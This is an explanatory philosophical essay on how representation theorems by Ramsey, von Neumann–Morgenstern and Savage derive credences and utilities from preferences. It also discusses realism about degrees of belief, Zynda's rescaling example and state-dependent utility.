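We had to assume that her credences in heads and tails add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out. Her indifference shows only that heads and tails have equal weight in her choices. Someone who gave each a weight of 0.4 would also be indifferent.

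The coin lets us compare differences in value. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D otherwise" and "B if heads, C otherwise", the halves cancel, leaving *u*(A) + *u*(D) = *u*(B) + *u*(C), so A exceeds B in utility by as much as C exceeds D. In particular, if she is indifferent between an outcome and an even gamble on two others, its utility is halfway between theirs. If we give the best prize a utility of 1 and the worst 0, we can find her credence in rain from just three of her indifferences.

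| She is indifferent between | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, and "best if heads, worst otherwise" | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 | coffee is worth 0.5 |
| juice, and "coffee if heads, worst otherwise" | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 | juice is worth 0.25 |
| juice, and "best if it rains, worst otherwise" | *P*(rain) × 1 + (1 − *P*(rain)) × 0 = 0.25 | her credence in rain is 0.25 |

In general, her credence is a ratio of two differences in value:

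*P*(rain) = (*u*(juice) − *u*(worst)) / (*u*(best) − *u*(worst)).

We set the utilities of the two prizes at 0 and 1, but we could have chosen 3 and 23. Coffee would then have a utility of 13 and juice 8, but the credence in rain would be (8 − 3) / (23 − 3), which is still 0.25. Ramsey's method therefore measures utility on an interval scale but determines a unique credence, as long as we keep the expected utility formula.

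The definition works only if it gives the same credence whatever the prizes are. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.25, she should value "coffee if it rains, worst otherwise" at 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If she values it at 0.2 instead, this gamble implies a credence of 0.4. Ramsey needed an axiom to exclude such cases. Elliott would also accept a looser result, in which the walker values every gamble on rain as if her credence were somewhere between 0.25 and 0.4.

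### Propositions that make no difference

The method begins with a coin toss whose result does not matter to the walker in itself. Ramsey called propositions of this kind "ethically neutral", though the term has nothing to do with ethics. If the condition affected the value of the prizes, as a heatwave affects the value of a cold drink, we could not infer anything definite about her credence from her indifference to swapping them.

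Ramsey defines a basic proposition as ethically neutral if the agent values equally any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true. Jordan Howard Sobel objected that hardly any proposition meets this definition. Few people care whether Dan Quayle, the former US vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head, but anyone would care in a world where they had bet on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey's two worlds must be alike in everything else, including who wins which bets. But this reply depends on logical atomism, the doctrine that the basic facts can vary independently of one another, which most philosophers now reject. The objection matters because Ramsey's first axiom asserts that an ethically neutral proposition with probability one half exists, and most of his other axioms rely on it.

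Elliott avoids the problem in a later version of the theorem by using prizes of equal value instead of identical ones. Suppose the walker does care about the weather. She values hot soup on a wet day exactly as much as ice cream on a dry day, and she values a cold pie on a wet day exactly as much as warm lemonade on a dry day, though less than the soup. The value of each prize already includes the effect of the weather. She then compares "soup if it rains, lemonade otherwise" with "pie if it rains, ice cream otherwise". The first gamble gives her the better prize if it rains, and the second gives her the better prize if it doesn't, so if she is indifferent between them, her credence in rain is one half.

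Ramsey also had to imagine how anyone could offer such options, since the outcomes in his system are nearly complete worlds. He supposed that the subject believed the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty". Jeffrey objected that a person who came to believe this would no longer have the beliefs we set out to measure. The philosopher Richard Bradley suggested asking people to choose as if the options were available, which disturbs their beliefs less but relies on their ability to imagine the choice.

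Ramsey soon changed his mind about what the method had measured. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability. He now regarded it as a condition that the theory of people as expected utility maximisers must meet to be consistent.

### The standard gamble

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered the case where the chances are known in advance, so there is no need to look for a proposition with probability one half. To find the utility of coffee, we offer the walker a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery ticket that gives her the best prize with some chance and the worst prize otherwise. We adjust the chance of the best prize until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at 50%, coffee has a utility of 0.5, and if she is indifferent between juice and a 25% ticket, juice has a utility of 0.25. Decision theorists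 call this procedure the standard gamble.

The theorem requires her preferences among lotteries to meet four conditions. They must be complete, so that she prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them, and they must be transitive. They must be continuous, so that for any outcome she ranks between two others, there is some lottery on those two that she finds equally good. They must also satisfy independence, so that if she prefers one lottery to another, she also prefers a mixture of the first and any third lottery to a mixture of the second and that third lottery in the same proportion.

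Suppose a lottery gives coffee with a chance of 40% and juice with a chance of 60%. Independence lets us replace each drink with the ticket that she values equally, which has a 50% chance of the best prize for coffee and a 25% chance for juice. Her overall chance of the best prize is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. We can reduce every lottery to a single ticket for the best prize in this way. She prefers the ticket with the greater chance, and that chance equals the expected utility of the original lottery.

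Continuity excludes outcomes that are incomparably bad. If the worst outcome is death, there must be some nonzero chance of death, however small, that the walker would accept when giving up coffee for a chance at the best prize. People already accept small risks of death for minor benefits, such as when they cross the road to buy coffee.

As with Ramsey's theorem, we choose the zero and the unit of the utility scale, so we cannot compare two people's utilities without some further assumption. If the walker and her friend both give coffee a utility of 0.5, coffee may still matter far more to one of them. The theorem also does not determine why the walker is indifferent at 50%. She might want coffee half as much as the best prize, measured from the worst, or she might want it less than that but dislike taking risks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that they had practically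 defined utility as the thing whose expectation one may calculate.

### Savage's route through bets

Savage measured credence first and utility second, the reverse of Ramsey's order. His system attaches no chances to the options and gives no single proposition a special role. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) explains the first step of the theorem. We offer the walker a choice between a bet that gives her coffee if it rains and juice otherwise, and a bet that gives her coffee if it snows and juice otherwise. If she prefers coffee to juice and prefers the first bet, we conclude that she thinks rain more likely than snow. An axiom called the Probability Principle requires that this test give a result for any two events, and that the result stay the same when we change the prizes.

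Choices of this kind put events in order of likelihood. To get numbers, we also need a counterpart to laying rods end to end when measuring length, and Savage's Sure-thing Principle provides one. Suppose two acts give the same outcome if a certain event does not occur. According to the principle, the walker's preference between them should depend only on what they give if the event does occur, so changing the shared outcome should make no difference. Suppose also that tomorrow's weather at noon will be exactly one of rain, snow, fog and sun. If the walker would rather bet on rain than on snow, the principle implies that she would rather bet on "rain or fog" than on "snow or fog". Adding fog to both sides keeps the order, just as extending two rods by the same amount keeps the longer one longer.

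One more axiom requires that, for any strict preference between acts, we can divide the possible states into events so unlikely that changing what an act gives in any one of them doesn't reverse the preference. The possible results of a long series of coin tosses can serve as these events. Suppose the walker thinks the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses are equally likely. We ask her whether she would rather bet on rain or bet that the tosses will match one of the sequences on a list. If she prefers rain to a list of 307 sequences but prefers a list of 308 to rain, her credence in rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. With twenty tosses there are over a million sequences, and the range is about a thousand times narrower. Only one probability function agrees with all the comparisons as the series gets longer.

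Once every event has a probability, each act becomes a lottery on its outcomes, and the standard gamble gives the utilities. These again form an interval scale. The probabilities are unique, but only if a prize is worth the same to the walker in every state. Bradley observes that someone may prefer £100 to a case of wine in normal times and the wine if inflation is high. The same difficulty affects the bets. If the prize were a raincoat, she might bet on rain because she wants the raincoat more when it rains, and we would wrongly conclude that she thinks rain likely. (In Jeffrey's theory, even a complete ranking of propositions usually fits more than one probability function.)

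### Consistency and richness

Among the axioms of these theorems, transitivity requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, so someone who violates it may be making a mistake. The axiom about small events, however, requires the world, or at least the person's imagination, to contain something like a long series of coin tosses, and it is not irrational to fail to imagine such a series.

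Theorists disagree about which of Savage's axioms are technical, or "structural", and which are principles of rational preference. According to Bradley, the philosopher Patrick Suppes counted only two as structural, the one about small events and the one that requires the person to prefer something to something else. Suppes's reason was that only these two assert that anything exists, and that neither follows from the existence of an expected utility description. The philosopher James Joyce added to the structural list the assumptions that every assignment of outcomes to states is an act the person can rank and that her ranking is complete. Bradley recognises only transitivity and the Sure-thing Principle as clear principles of rational preference. Bradley regards the Probability Principle as a requirement of coherence between beliefs and preferences, and the requirement that preferences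 stay the same across states as a guide to describing outcomes and states properly.

Completeness, the condition that a person can compare any two acts, is hard to classify because it follows from the description that the theorem is meant to establish. If every act has an exact expected utility, any two acts can be compared. But this does not make completeness a requirement of rationality. Elliott imagines a magician with a biased coin and an old pack of cards. You do not know which way the coin is biased or how many cards are missing. It seems unlikely that you are exactly 1.1 times, or any other exact number of times, as confident in heads as in drawing a red card. The usual remedy is to represent your opinions with a set of probability functions, one for each way of filling the gaps in your ranking, and to attribute to you only what all the functions agree on.

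Ramsey's existence axioms are even more demanding than Savage's requirement of small events. One requires an outcome halfway in value between any two others, which, as Elliott notes, means there must be infinitely many outcomes. Another requires that, for any outcome and any difference in value, some outcome is better by that difference. If the worst outcome were worth 0 and the best 1, there would also have to be an outcome worth 2, so Ramsey's system can't have a best outcome.

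Elliott's later version allows a finite list of outcomes, but they must in effect be evenly spaced in value. The walker's menu fails this condition because nothing on it is worth 0.75, but we still found her credence in rain. The axiom guarantees that the method works for every proposition, but the method can work for some propositions even when the axiom is not met.

When the method cannot give an exact number, it can often give a range. Suppose the walker values water the same as an even gamble on juice and the worst prize, so water is worth 0.125. She ranks the snow gamble, "best if it snows, worst otherwise", above water and below juice, and she values nothing on the menu exactly the same as this gamble. Her credence in snow is then between 0.125 and 0.25. Without water and juice on the menu, we could infer only that it is between 0 and 0.5, because she ranks the snow gamble below coffee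 and above the worst prize. Adding a drink she values halfway between water and juice would halve the first range.

Elliott complains that critics of representation theorems often write as if a theorem that doesn't fix a unique number for each credence places no limits on credences at all. Most people's preferences are probably rich enough to give fairly narrow ranges for ordinary propositions, and their credences are probably no more exact than that. Ramsey took a similar view, comparing a full treatment of the mathematics to "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

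To measure someone's credence in rain, we need two prizes that she does not value equally. Without this richness condition, we cannot even find a range for her credence. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes and therefore between all gambles. Every probability function fits the monk's preferences equally well, but the monk presumably still has opinions about the weather. Elliott replies that a credence is a state with a typical causal role, and that the monk's states would have their usual effects if the monk began to want things. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that credences are connected with preferences, but Elliott thereby concedes that the monk's actual preferences do not fix the monk's credences.

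### Starting from confidence

The monk might well be more confident of rain than of snow. Another tradition starts from comparisons of confidence like this one and tries to derive probabilities from them without mentioning preferences. In this tradition, joining two incompatible propositions with "or" corresponds to laying rods end to end. If someone is more confident of rain than of snow, she should be more confident of "rain or fog" than of "snow or fog". Savage found the same pattern in bets, but here it is a condition on confidence itself.

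In 1931, Bruno de Finetti began studying when probabilities can represent a person's judgments about which propositions are more likely. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found necessary and sufficient conditions for this when there are finitely many propositions, and Dana Scott simplified them in 1964. Most of these conditions are straightforward. The person must rank any two propositions against each other, allowing ties, nothing may rank below a contradiction, and a logical truth must rank above a contradiction.

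Scott's main axiom applies to pairs of lists that are certain to contain equally many truths. For example, the lists "rain, no rain" and "wind, no wind" each contain exactly one truth, whatever happens. If someone is at least as confident of rain as of wind, the axiom requires her to be at least as confident of no wind as of no rain. It extends this requirement to lists of any length.

These conditions guarantee that some probability function fits, but many may fit. Suppose that tomorrow will bring exactly one of rain, cloud or sun. The walker is more confident of rain than of "cloud or sun", and more confident of cloud than of sun. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit all her comparisons, and so do 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. Which set she uses can change which choice is best. Suppose she can have either £1 if it rains or £2 if it does not, and her utilities are proportional to the money. The £2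 bet has the higher expected utility under the first set (0.8 against 0.6), but the £1 bet does under the second (0.9 against 0.2). She should choose the £1 bet if her credence in rain is above two thirds, and her comparisons do not determine whether it is.

A richer set of comparisons can remove this freedom. Adding coin tosses would do so, as in Savage's theorem. Suppes and Mario Zanotti instead extended the comparisons to totals, in which a proposition may count more than once. We might ask the walker whether rain, counted once, has a higher expected total than "no rain" counted twice. Her answer would show whether her credence in rain is above two thirds. Suppes and Zanotti insisted that these comparisons are of belief, not value. But Elliott finds it unclear what such a total means for a proposition like "there are dogs", which is either true or false. Suppes's illustration was the number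 of heads in five tosses of a coin, where there are five separate events to count. For rain tomorrow, the natural way to explain the question is as a choice between bets at different stakes, which relies on preferences again.

The standard version of the confidence approach also requires logical omniscience. If one proposition logically implies another, the person must never be more confident of the first than of the second. For example, "it will be windy" is equivalent to "it will be windy and rainy, or windy and not rainy". Those two cases exclude each other, so the number for "windy" is the sum of their numbers. Since neither number can be negative, "windy" must get at least as high a number as "windy and rainy". But people make mistakes about implications, especially complicated ones, and someone who has made such a mistake still seems able to be much more confident of one thing than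 of another, or about half as confident.

Ramsey's method can assign numbers to a person whose credences violate the laws of probability, because it measures each credence separately. Suppose a walker values "best outcome if it is windy and rainy, worst otherwise" the same as coffee, which is halfway between her worst and best outcomes. She values "best outcome if it is windy, worst otherwise" the same as juice, which is a quarter of the way from worst to best. Her credence is then 0.5 that it is windy and rainy, but only 0.25 that it is windy. No probability function allows this, because wind and rain together can't be more probable than wind. The method requires only that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Elliott considers it a considerable advantage that the same account of what the numbers mean applies to people who reason perfectly and to people who do not.

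Elliott also tries to relax the confidence approach by adding the numbers of two propositions only when the person gives their conjunction her lowest level of confidence, whether or not logic rules the conjunction out. Some people who are not logically omniscient then get numbers on a ratio scale. But if a person gives contradictions her lowest level of confidence, every pair of logically incompatible propositions qualifies, and she must again be logically omniscient. The proposal therefore helps only with people who are more confident of a contradiction than of something else, and ordinary mistakes about implications need not involve anything so strange.

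## Which features of the numbers correspond to something in the agent

Ramsey's and Savage's methods assign a person unique credences only because they hold the expected utility formula fixed. If we change the formula, other numbers can fit her preferences equally well, including some that break the laws of probability. A realist, who thinks credences help to cause preferences, then has to say which features of the numbers describe the person and which come from the notation.

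### Zynda's example

Most of this debate uses an example from Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). The example replaces each probability *p* of someone who maximises expected utility with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. The walker with the umbrella had credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, which become 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, but the certainty that it will either rain or not gets 10, so dividing by a constant won't turn them into probabilities.

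The new numbers don't work in the old formula, because the advice would depend on how many kinds of dry weather we list. If we multiply each utility by its new number and add, taking the umbrella gets 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 = 55 and leaving it gets 6.4 × 0 + 4.6 × 10 = 46. If we then divide dry weather into sun, cloud and fog, each of these events has its own extra 1, so the totals become 65 for taking the umbrella and 66 for leaving it.

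Zynda therefore changes the formula as well. For each event, we multiply the utility by the new number and then subtract the utility once:

*V*(*A*) = [*b*(*s*₁) · *u*(*A*(*s*₁)) − *u*(*A*(*s*₁))] + [*b*(*s*₂) · *u*(*A*(*s*₂)) − *u*(*A*(*s*₂))] + …

Since *b* is 9*p* + 1, each bracket equals (9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*pu*, so the sum is nine times the expected utility. Taking the umbrella scores 45 and leaving it scores 36, however finely we divide the weather. Multiplying both totals by nine doesn't change which is larger, so the new numbers with the new formula give the same preferences as before.

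*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds a version that multiplies instead of adding. It replaces each probability *p* with 10 to the power *p*, which gives about 3.98 for rain and 2.51 for no rain. To score an act, we raise each event's number to the power of the utility the act would bring in that event, then multiply the results. Taking the umbrella scores 3.98⁵ × 2.51⁵, or 10⁵ without the rounding, and leaving it scores 3.98⁰ × 2.51¹⁰, or 10⁴. The exponents are the original expected utilities, so all three descriptions fit the same choices, and we can't use the walker's choices to distinguish between them.

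### Being describable as having credences

The example is a problem for a well-known argument for probabilism, the view that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. As Christensen (2001) sets out the argument in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, its first premise is that an ideally rational person's preferences meet the conditions of a representation theorem. The theorem shows that we can then describe her as maximising expected utility with certain probabilities and utilities. The last premise, which Christensen calls Representation Accuracy, is that these are her actual credences and utilities. Without it, the argument shows only that we can describe her as having probabilistic credences, and in Zynda's example we can equally well describe her as having credences of another kind. The philosopher Alan Hájek asked why we should favour the probabilistic description.

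Meacham and Weisberg make the same objection without using alternative numbers, through the example of a bank machine that we can describe as a tireless human teller. In their example about rationality, Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking the aged whisky in front of him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. If his preferences as a whole match those of some possible puritan who maximises expected utility, they meet every condition of the theorem. The theorem therefore gives no grounds for criticising Jones, although he is acting against his own beliefs and desires.

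One response is to make Representation Accuracy true by definition, so that a credence just is whatever combines with utilities to produce preferences in this way. Christensen objects that credences have many other effects. A man who grows more confident that there is a stranger in his house becomes more willing to bet on it, but also more afraid and more inclined to say so. An athlete may perform badly because he has little confidence of succeeding, and patients often improve because they are confident that they have taken an effective medicine. If confidence were only a readiness to prefer certain bets, it would be unclear why it goes along with fear. The numbers that best fit a person's preferences might also differ from those that best fit her fears and inferences, and the first set need not be the correct one. Meacham and Weisberg add that the definition would make the advice to maximise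 expected utility empty, just as constructivism does.

Elliott accepts that a representation theorem can't show that anyone has credences, but says it was never meant to. Physicists don't need a theorem about momentum to show that mass exists, and Ramsey likewise took his psychological theory for granted. On this view, we assume that credences exist and use the theorem to explain how numbers can represent them.

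Elliott's treatment of mass also suggests an answer to Christensen. Mass affects how strongly an object resists acceleration, how strongly it attracts other objects and whether a white dwarf star collapses. A full account of what mass is might have to mention all these effects, but we need only a few of them to explain why "twice the mass" makes sense. Similarly, fear and evidence may belong in an account of what belief is, even if belief's connection with preference is enough to explain the numbers.

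This reply explains convincingly what the theorems are for, but it makes the numbers depend on the background theory. If beliefs and desires produce preferences by some rule other than expected utility, the numbers we calculate with the expected utility formula may not measure belief. Meacham and Weisberg think that psychologists already have more accurate rules that are just as general. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, reduces the dependence with a representation theorem that makes only weak assumptions about rationality. We can use it to define or measure subjective probabilities for people who are partly irrational and don't maximise expected utility. A method that starts from preferences must still assume some connection between preference and belief, but that connection need not be exactly the expected utility formula.

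### Whether only the ordering is real

Zynda considered a compromise called weak realism. People really have degrees of belief, but the only real features of these are the ones that every successful description shares. The walker's original credences and Zynda's replacements agree that she thinks rain more likely than no rain. They disagree about the ratio, which is 1.5 in the original numbers and about 1.4 in the new ones. Zynda concluded that degree of belief becomes "a purely ordinal notion", and later writers have generally understood this to mean that only the ordering is real. (*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* suggests that Zynda may have meant only that the real features are not numerical.)

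Weak realism is compatible with a version of probabilism. De Finetti's conditions on comparisons of confidence still apply, and according to Meacham and Weisberg they rule out some rival theories of rational belief.

The view also seems to follow naturally from Christensen's own repair of the argument for probabilism. Christensen replaces Representation Accuracy with the rule that someone who is more confident of one proposition than another should prefer to stake a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg reply that many sets of numbers satisfy this rule. One of them replaces *p* with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, so that an impossibility gets −1, heads on a fair coin gets 0 and a certainty gets infinity. These numbers break every law of probability, but they satisfy the rule because they keep propositions in the same order, and the rule is only about order. Someone who answers that they describe the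 same beliefs in another notation seems to concede that only the order of the numbers represents anything about those beliefs.

The walker is choosing between a bet that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £2 if it does not. If her utilities are proportional to the money, she should take the £2 bet when her credence in rain is 0.6 and the £1 bet when it is 0.7. In both cases, she ranks rain as more likely than no rain and less likely than a certainty. If her beliefs consisted only of that ranking, two people with the same beliefs and desires could both follow the expected utility rule and choose differently.

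Meacham and Weisberg mention other losses. We could no longer say that someone thinks one thing much more likely than another, or that she is more confident of rain than her friend is. We would also find it harder to explain why people can choose without deliberation whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but need a little thought to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney as the alien. The natural explanation is that their confidence differs enormously between the first two propositions and only slightly between the second two.

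Someone who thinks comparisons are fundamental can reply that the betting example includes too few propositions. If the walker also compares rain with the results of many coin tosses, as in Savage's theorem, credences of 0.6 and 0.7 produce different orderings, which can explain the different choices. Comparisons can also give meaning to ratios of confidence. If propositions Y and Z can't both be true and she finds them equally likely, then she is twice as confident of X as of Y when she finds X exactly as likely as "Y or Z". The philosopher Orri Stefánsson defends a view of this kind, on which comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical degrees of belief are not.

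This reply seems to work for people whose comparisons are plentiful and logically coherent. But someone who has never thought about coin tosses will still choose one of the two bets, and her confidence that it will rain will presumably affect her choice. Elliott looks for the ratio in the choice itself. If she is twice as confident of X as of Y, then replacing a bad outcome with a good one if X is true should improve her prospects twice as much as the same replacement if Y is true. She can satisfy this condition without any opinion about "Y or Z".

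Elliott also rejects the principle that led Zynda to weak realism. The numbers *p* and 9*p* + 1 have the same order and the same ratios of differences. Squaring the second set changes those ratios, but the squared numbers fit the same preferences if we adjust the formula again. Any reversible change of numbers will do, even one that puts them in the opposite order. For example, we could replace each *p* with 1 − *p*, giving rain 0.4 and no rain 0.6, and then weight each utility by 1 minus the new number. If only the features shared by all successful descriptions were real, the ordering would not be real either.

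### When two theories say the same thing

A realist still has to say which changes to the numbers matter. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes three positions. One of them, numerical realism, holds that at most one set of numbers correctly describes a person's credences. This is a natural assumption for students who are new to putting probabilities in decision tables, and the paper also finds it in one of Hájek's arguments. Hájek denies that Zynda's numbers are only a different notation, because probabilism requires credences to obey the standard axioms and Zynda's numbers break them. But the axioms apply to mathematical functions, not to states of a person such as credences. If probabilism says only that some probability function *p* can accurately describe a rational person's credences, it allows that 9*p* + 1 describes them accurately too.

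Scalar realism allows a choice of unit, since we can multiply all the walker's credences by ten and get the same preferences without changing anything else in the theory. It doesn't allow 6.4 and 4.6, because those numbers fit her preferences only if we change the formula.

Under structural realism, which the paper defends, we can change the formula along with the numbers. The argument for it is an analogy with length. By Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is its stiffness multiplied by the distance stretched. A spring with a stiffness of 3 newtons per metre needs 6 newtons for a stretch of 2 metres. On Elliott's multiplicative "schmeter" scale, a stretch of 2 metres is 4 and no stretch is 1. If we put these numbers into the old law, we get a force of 3 newtons for an unstretched spring. The spring itself hasn't changed, so we only have to rewrite the law, by converting force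 in the same way (6 newtons becomes 2⁶ = 64) and raising the stretch to the power of the stiffness. For a stretch of 2 metres, this gives 4³ = 64, which matches the converted force.

To decide when two decision theories differ only in this way, the paper compares all the combinations of credences, utilities and preferences that each theory allows. The theories say the same thing if we can translate between them under these conditions:

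- A single reversible conversion turns every credence in one theory into its counterpart in the other, and a single reversible conversion does the same for utilities.
- Credences and utilities stay independent, so that any credences a theory permits can go with any utilities it permits.
- Preferences fit a pair of credences and utilities in one theory exactly when they fit the translated pair in the other.

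Zynda's version passes because converting each credence *p* to 9*p* + 1, leaving the utilities unchanged and applying the new formula yields the same preferences for every such pair. The multiplicative version passes for the same reason. Two other ways of reproducing the same preferences fail. One distorts the credences and then corrects for this with a separate function for attitudes to risk. The other changes the credences and lets the utility of an outcome vary with the state.

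| Change to the walker's description | Numerical realism | Scalar realism | Structural realism | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply credences by 10 | different | same | same | same |
| Use 9*p* + 1 and Zynda's formula | different | different | same | same |
| Use 10 to the power *p* and multiply | different | different | same | same |
| Distort credences and correct for it with a risk function | different | different | different | same |
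| Change credences and let utilities vary with the state | different | different | different | same |

In the last case, no single conversion works for all utilities. If the new credence in rain is half the old one, utilities in rain must double to compensate, while utilities in dry weather must change by some other factor, so an outcome that had one utility now needs one for each kind of weather. The risk function is a less clear case. On the usual interpretation, it represents an extra attitude that an expected utility maximiser does not have. But we could also regard the distorted credence and the risk function as two components of what expected utility theory represents with one number. The paper accepts this possibility, and says that the richer theory then describes the same credence in more detail, so the two theories still differ in meaning.

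The criterion is clearly better than asking what all the descriptions share. It explains how Zynda's numbers can be harmless without implying that only order matters. But it requires some judgement. The paper's general version depends on how we match the parts of one theory with those of another, and an artificial matching could make very different theories count as equivalent. The paper uses the natural matchings and expresses doubt that there are sensible alternatives.

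The criterion also can't show that realism is true, since someone who thinks credences are only a way of summarising preferences can accept all the algebra. But it makes the realist's claim more definite. The question becomes whether two quantities that can vary separately jointly determine what the walker prefers, rather than whether there is a 0.6 in her head.

### Whether utility measures strength of desire

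We can change utilities in the same way as credences. In the standard gamble, coffee got a utility of 0.5 because the walker was indifferent between it and a ticket with a 50% chance of the best prize and a 50% chance of the worst. If we square all her utilities, the best prize stays at 1 and the worst at 0, but coffee drops to 0.25. If we also change the formula to average the square roots of the new numbers, the ticket gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and coffee gets √0.25 = 0.5. She is still indifferent between them, and all her other preferences among lotteries stay the same.

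Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is therefore consistent with two explanations of the walker's choices. Coffee may matter to her half as much as the best prize, or it may matter only a quarter as much, with her dislike of risk accounting for the rest of its utility.

The difference became important in a dispute about utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if its own preferences and those of each member meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and if it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that these utilities represent preferences among lotteries and need not measure anyone's well-being. John Weymark developed the objection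 in 1991, arguing that the theorem concerns how we can represent society's preferences and has no special connection with utilitarianism.

Suppose that two people's well-being can be measured from 0 to 100, and that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 64 and 4, and another gives them 36 and 25. The first policy has the greater total well-being, 68 against 61, so it ranks higher under utilitarianism. But its utilities are 8 and 2, which add up to 10, while those of the second are 6 and 5, which add up to 11. If society gives both people equal weight, the second policy therefore ranks higher by Harsanyi's sum.

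Harsanyi replied that people's willingness to take risks shows how much the prizes matter to them. Someone may accept poor odds of winning a prize because it is extremely important to her. The reply is plausible for many choices, but it assumes that nothing else affects people's willingness to take risks. Harsanyi also held that the axioms exclude any liking or dislike of gambling itself. They do exclude some of these attitudes, such as an attachment to certainty that makes someone violate independence, but they don't exclude the cautious walker, whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

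Another way to defend Harsanyi is to question whether the two stories about the walker really differ. Broome suggests that our ordinary idea of how much better one thing is than another is imprecise, and that it may get a precise meaning from how we weigh goods against each other under uncertainty. If strength of desire also gets its precise meaning this way, there is no further fact about whether coffee matters a half or a quarter as much, and the squared utilities are only another notation. The squared utilities also pass the test for notational variants in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, since a single conversion turns every old utility into a new one.

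But strength of desire may have other effects, just as confidence affects fear as well as bets. We could ask the walker to compare the improvement from the worst prize to coffee with the improvement from coffee to the best prize. If coffee has a utility of 0.5, the two are equal, and if it has a utility of 0.25, the second is three times as large as the first. Suppose she says that the second is about three times as large, and works about three times as hard for it. Her utility of 0.5 for coffee would then seem to combine how much she wants it with how she feels about risk, much as one credence might combine two components. Behaviourally minded economists distrust such questions because the answers are not choices among options. Mentalists count the answers as evidence, but to show that utility differs from desire, the answers must be consistent with one another and with other signs of what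 she wants.

Utilities might absorb more than attitudes to risk. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people would drive across town to save $10 on groceries, paying $40 instead of $50, but not to save $10 on a computer, paying $2,285 instead of $2,295. We can still describe such people as maximising expected utility if we suppose that they get special satisfaction from a large percentage discount. But if we do this for every habit, impulse and bias, utility becomes what Meacham and Weisberg call "the residue of preference once belief is factored out". A number of that kind could predict whether someone will make the drive without measuring how much she wants the $10.

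## Why choices may fail to separate probability from utility

Someone may pay a lot for a bet because she thinks she will probably win, or because the prize would matter a great deal to her. Expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, so if we lower a probability and raise the matching utilities by the right amount, all the person's preferences stay the same.

Suppose the walker thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that some act would give her an outcome with a utility of 8 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. The act's expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7. Now suppose instead that her credence in rain is ¼, but that every outcome has twice the utility we first assumed if it rains, and two thirds of that utility if it doesn't. The act's expected utility is ¼ × 16 + ¾ × 4, which is still 7. Every other act also has the same expected utility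 under both descriptions, because ¼ × 2 and ¾ × ⅔ are both ½, so no choice among acts could show which description of her is correct.

Utilities that vary in this way with the state in which a person receives an outcome are called state-dependent. If we allow them, the same choices fit almost any credences. We can replace the walker's credence *p* in a state with any other positive number *q*, as long as the new credences add up to 1, and multiply all the utilities in that state by *p*/*q*, which leaves every expected utility unchanged. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that we could even describe every person as finding all states equally likely.

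Savage's probabilities are unique only on the condition that utility does not vary with the state. His axioms cannot supply this condition because they restrict preferences, and the same preferences can be described with utilities that vary with the state or with utilities that don't. The economist Edi Karni calls the condition a convention. Ramsey's method needs it too. Someone who doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails may have a credence of ½ in heads, or she may have a credence of ⅓ and value every prize twice as much if the coin lands heads. Ramsey excluded the second possibility by requiring that the coin make no difference to the value of the prizes, but we cannot check this by offering her more bets on the coin.

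### Insurance and exchange rates

Insurance against illness is a common case in which utility plausibly depends on the state, here whether the person is ill. Suppose a woman is indifferent between having no insurance and having a small policy that costs her £25 if she stays healthy and leaves her £100 better off if she falls ill. If a pound is worth the same to her in sickness and in health, her credence in falling ill is 0.2, since 0.2 × 100 = 0.8 × 25. But a pound may be worth twice as much to her when she is ill, because she would have to pay for care, and then her credence is 1/9. If a pound is worth half as much to her when she is ill, perhaps because she could no longer travel, her credence is 1/3.

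Economists who study insurance often let utility depend on health. Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that this usually causes no difficulty, because these economists are not trying to discover anyone's beliefs. It can cause difficulty with rare disasters such as epidemics and terrorist attacks. Statistics on these are scarce and a poor guide to what customers expect, so an insurer may need to know both how likely customers think a disaster is and how much they would value the payout.

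Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *State-Dependent Utilities* uses exchange rates to show that the choice of prize can determine which probabilities we infer from choices. In a version with Baccelli's numbers, a florin will be worth either one or two crowns tomorrow. A trader is indifferent between a bet that pays 20 crowns if the rate is one and a bet that pays 20 crowns if it is two. If a crown is worth the same to her at either rate, she thinks the two rates equally likely.

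In florins, the first bet pays 20 and the second pays 10. If a florin is worth the same to her at either rate, her credence that the rate will be one is ⅓, since ⅓ × 20 = ⅔ × 10. Her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms whichever currency we use. To decide between ½ and ⅓, we would have to know which currency, if either, is worth the same to her at either rate, and we can't learn that from her bets.

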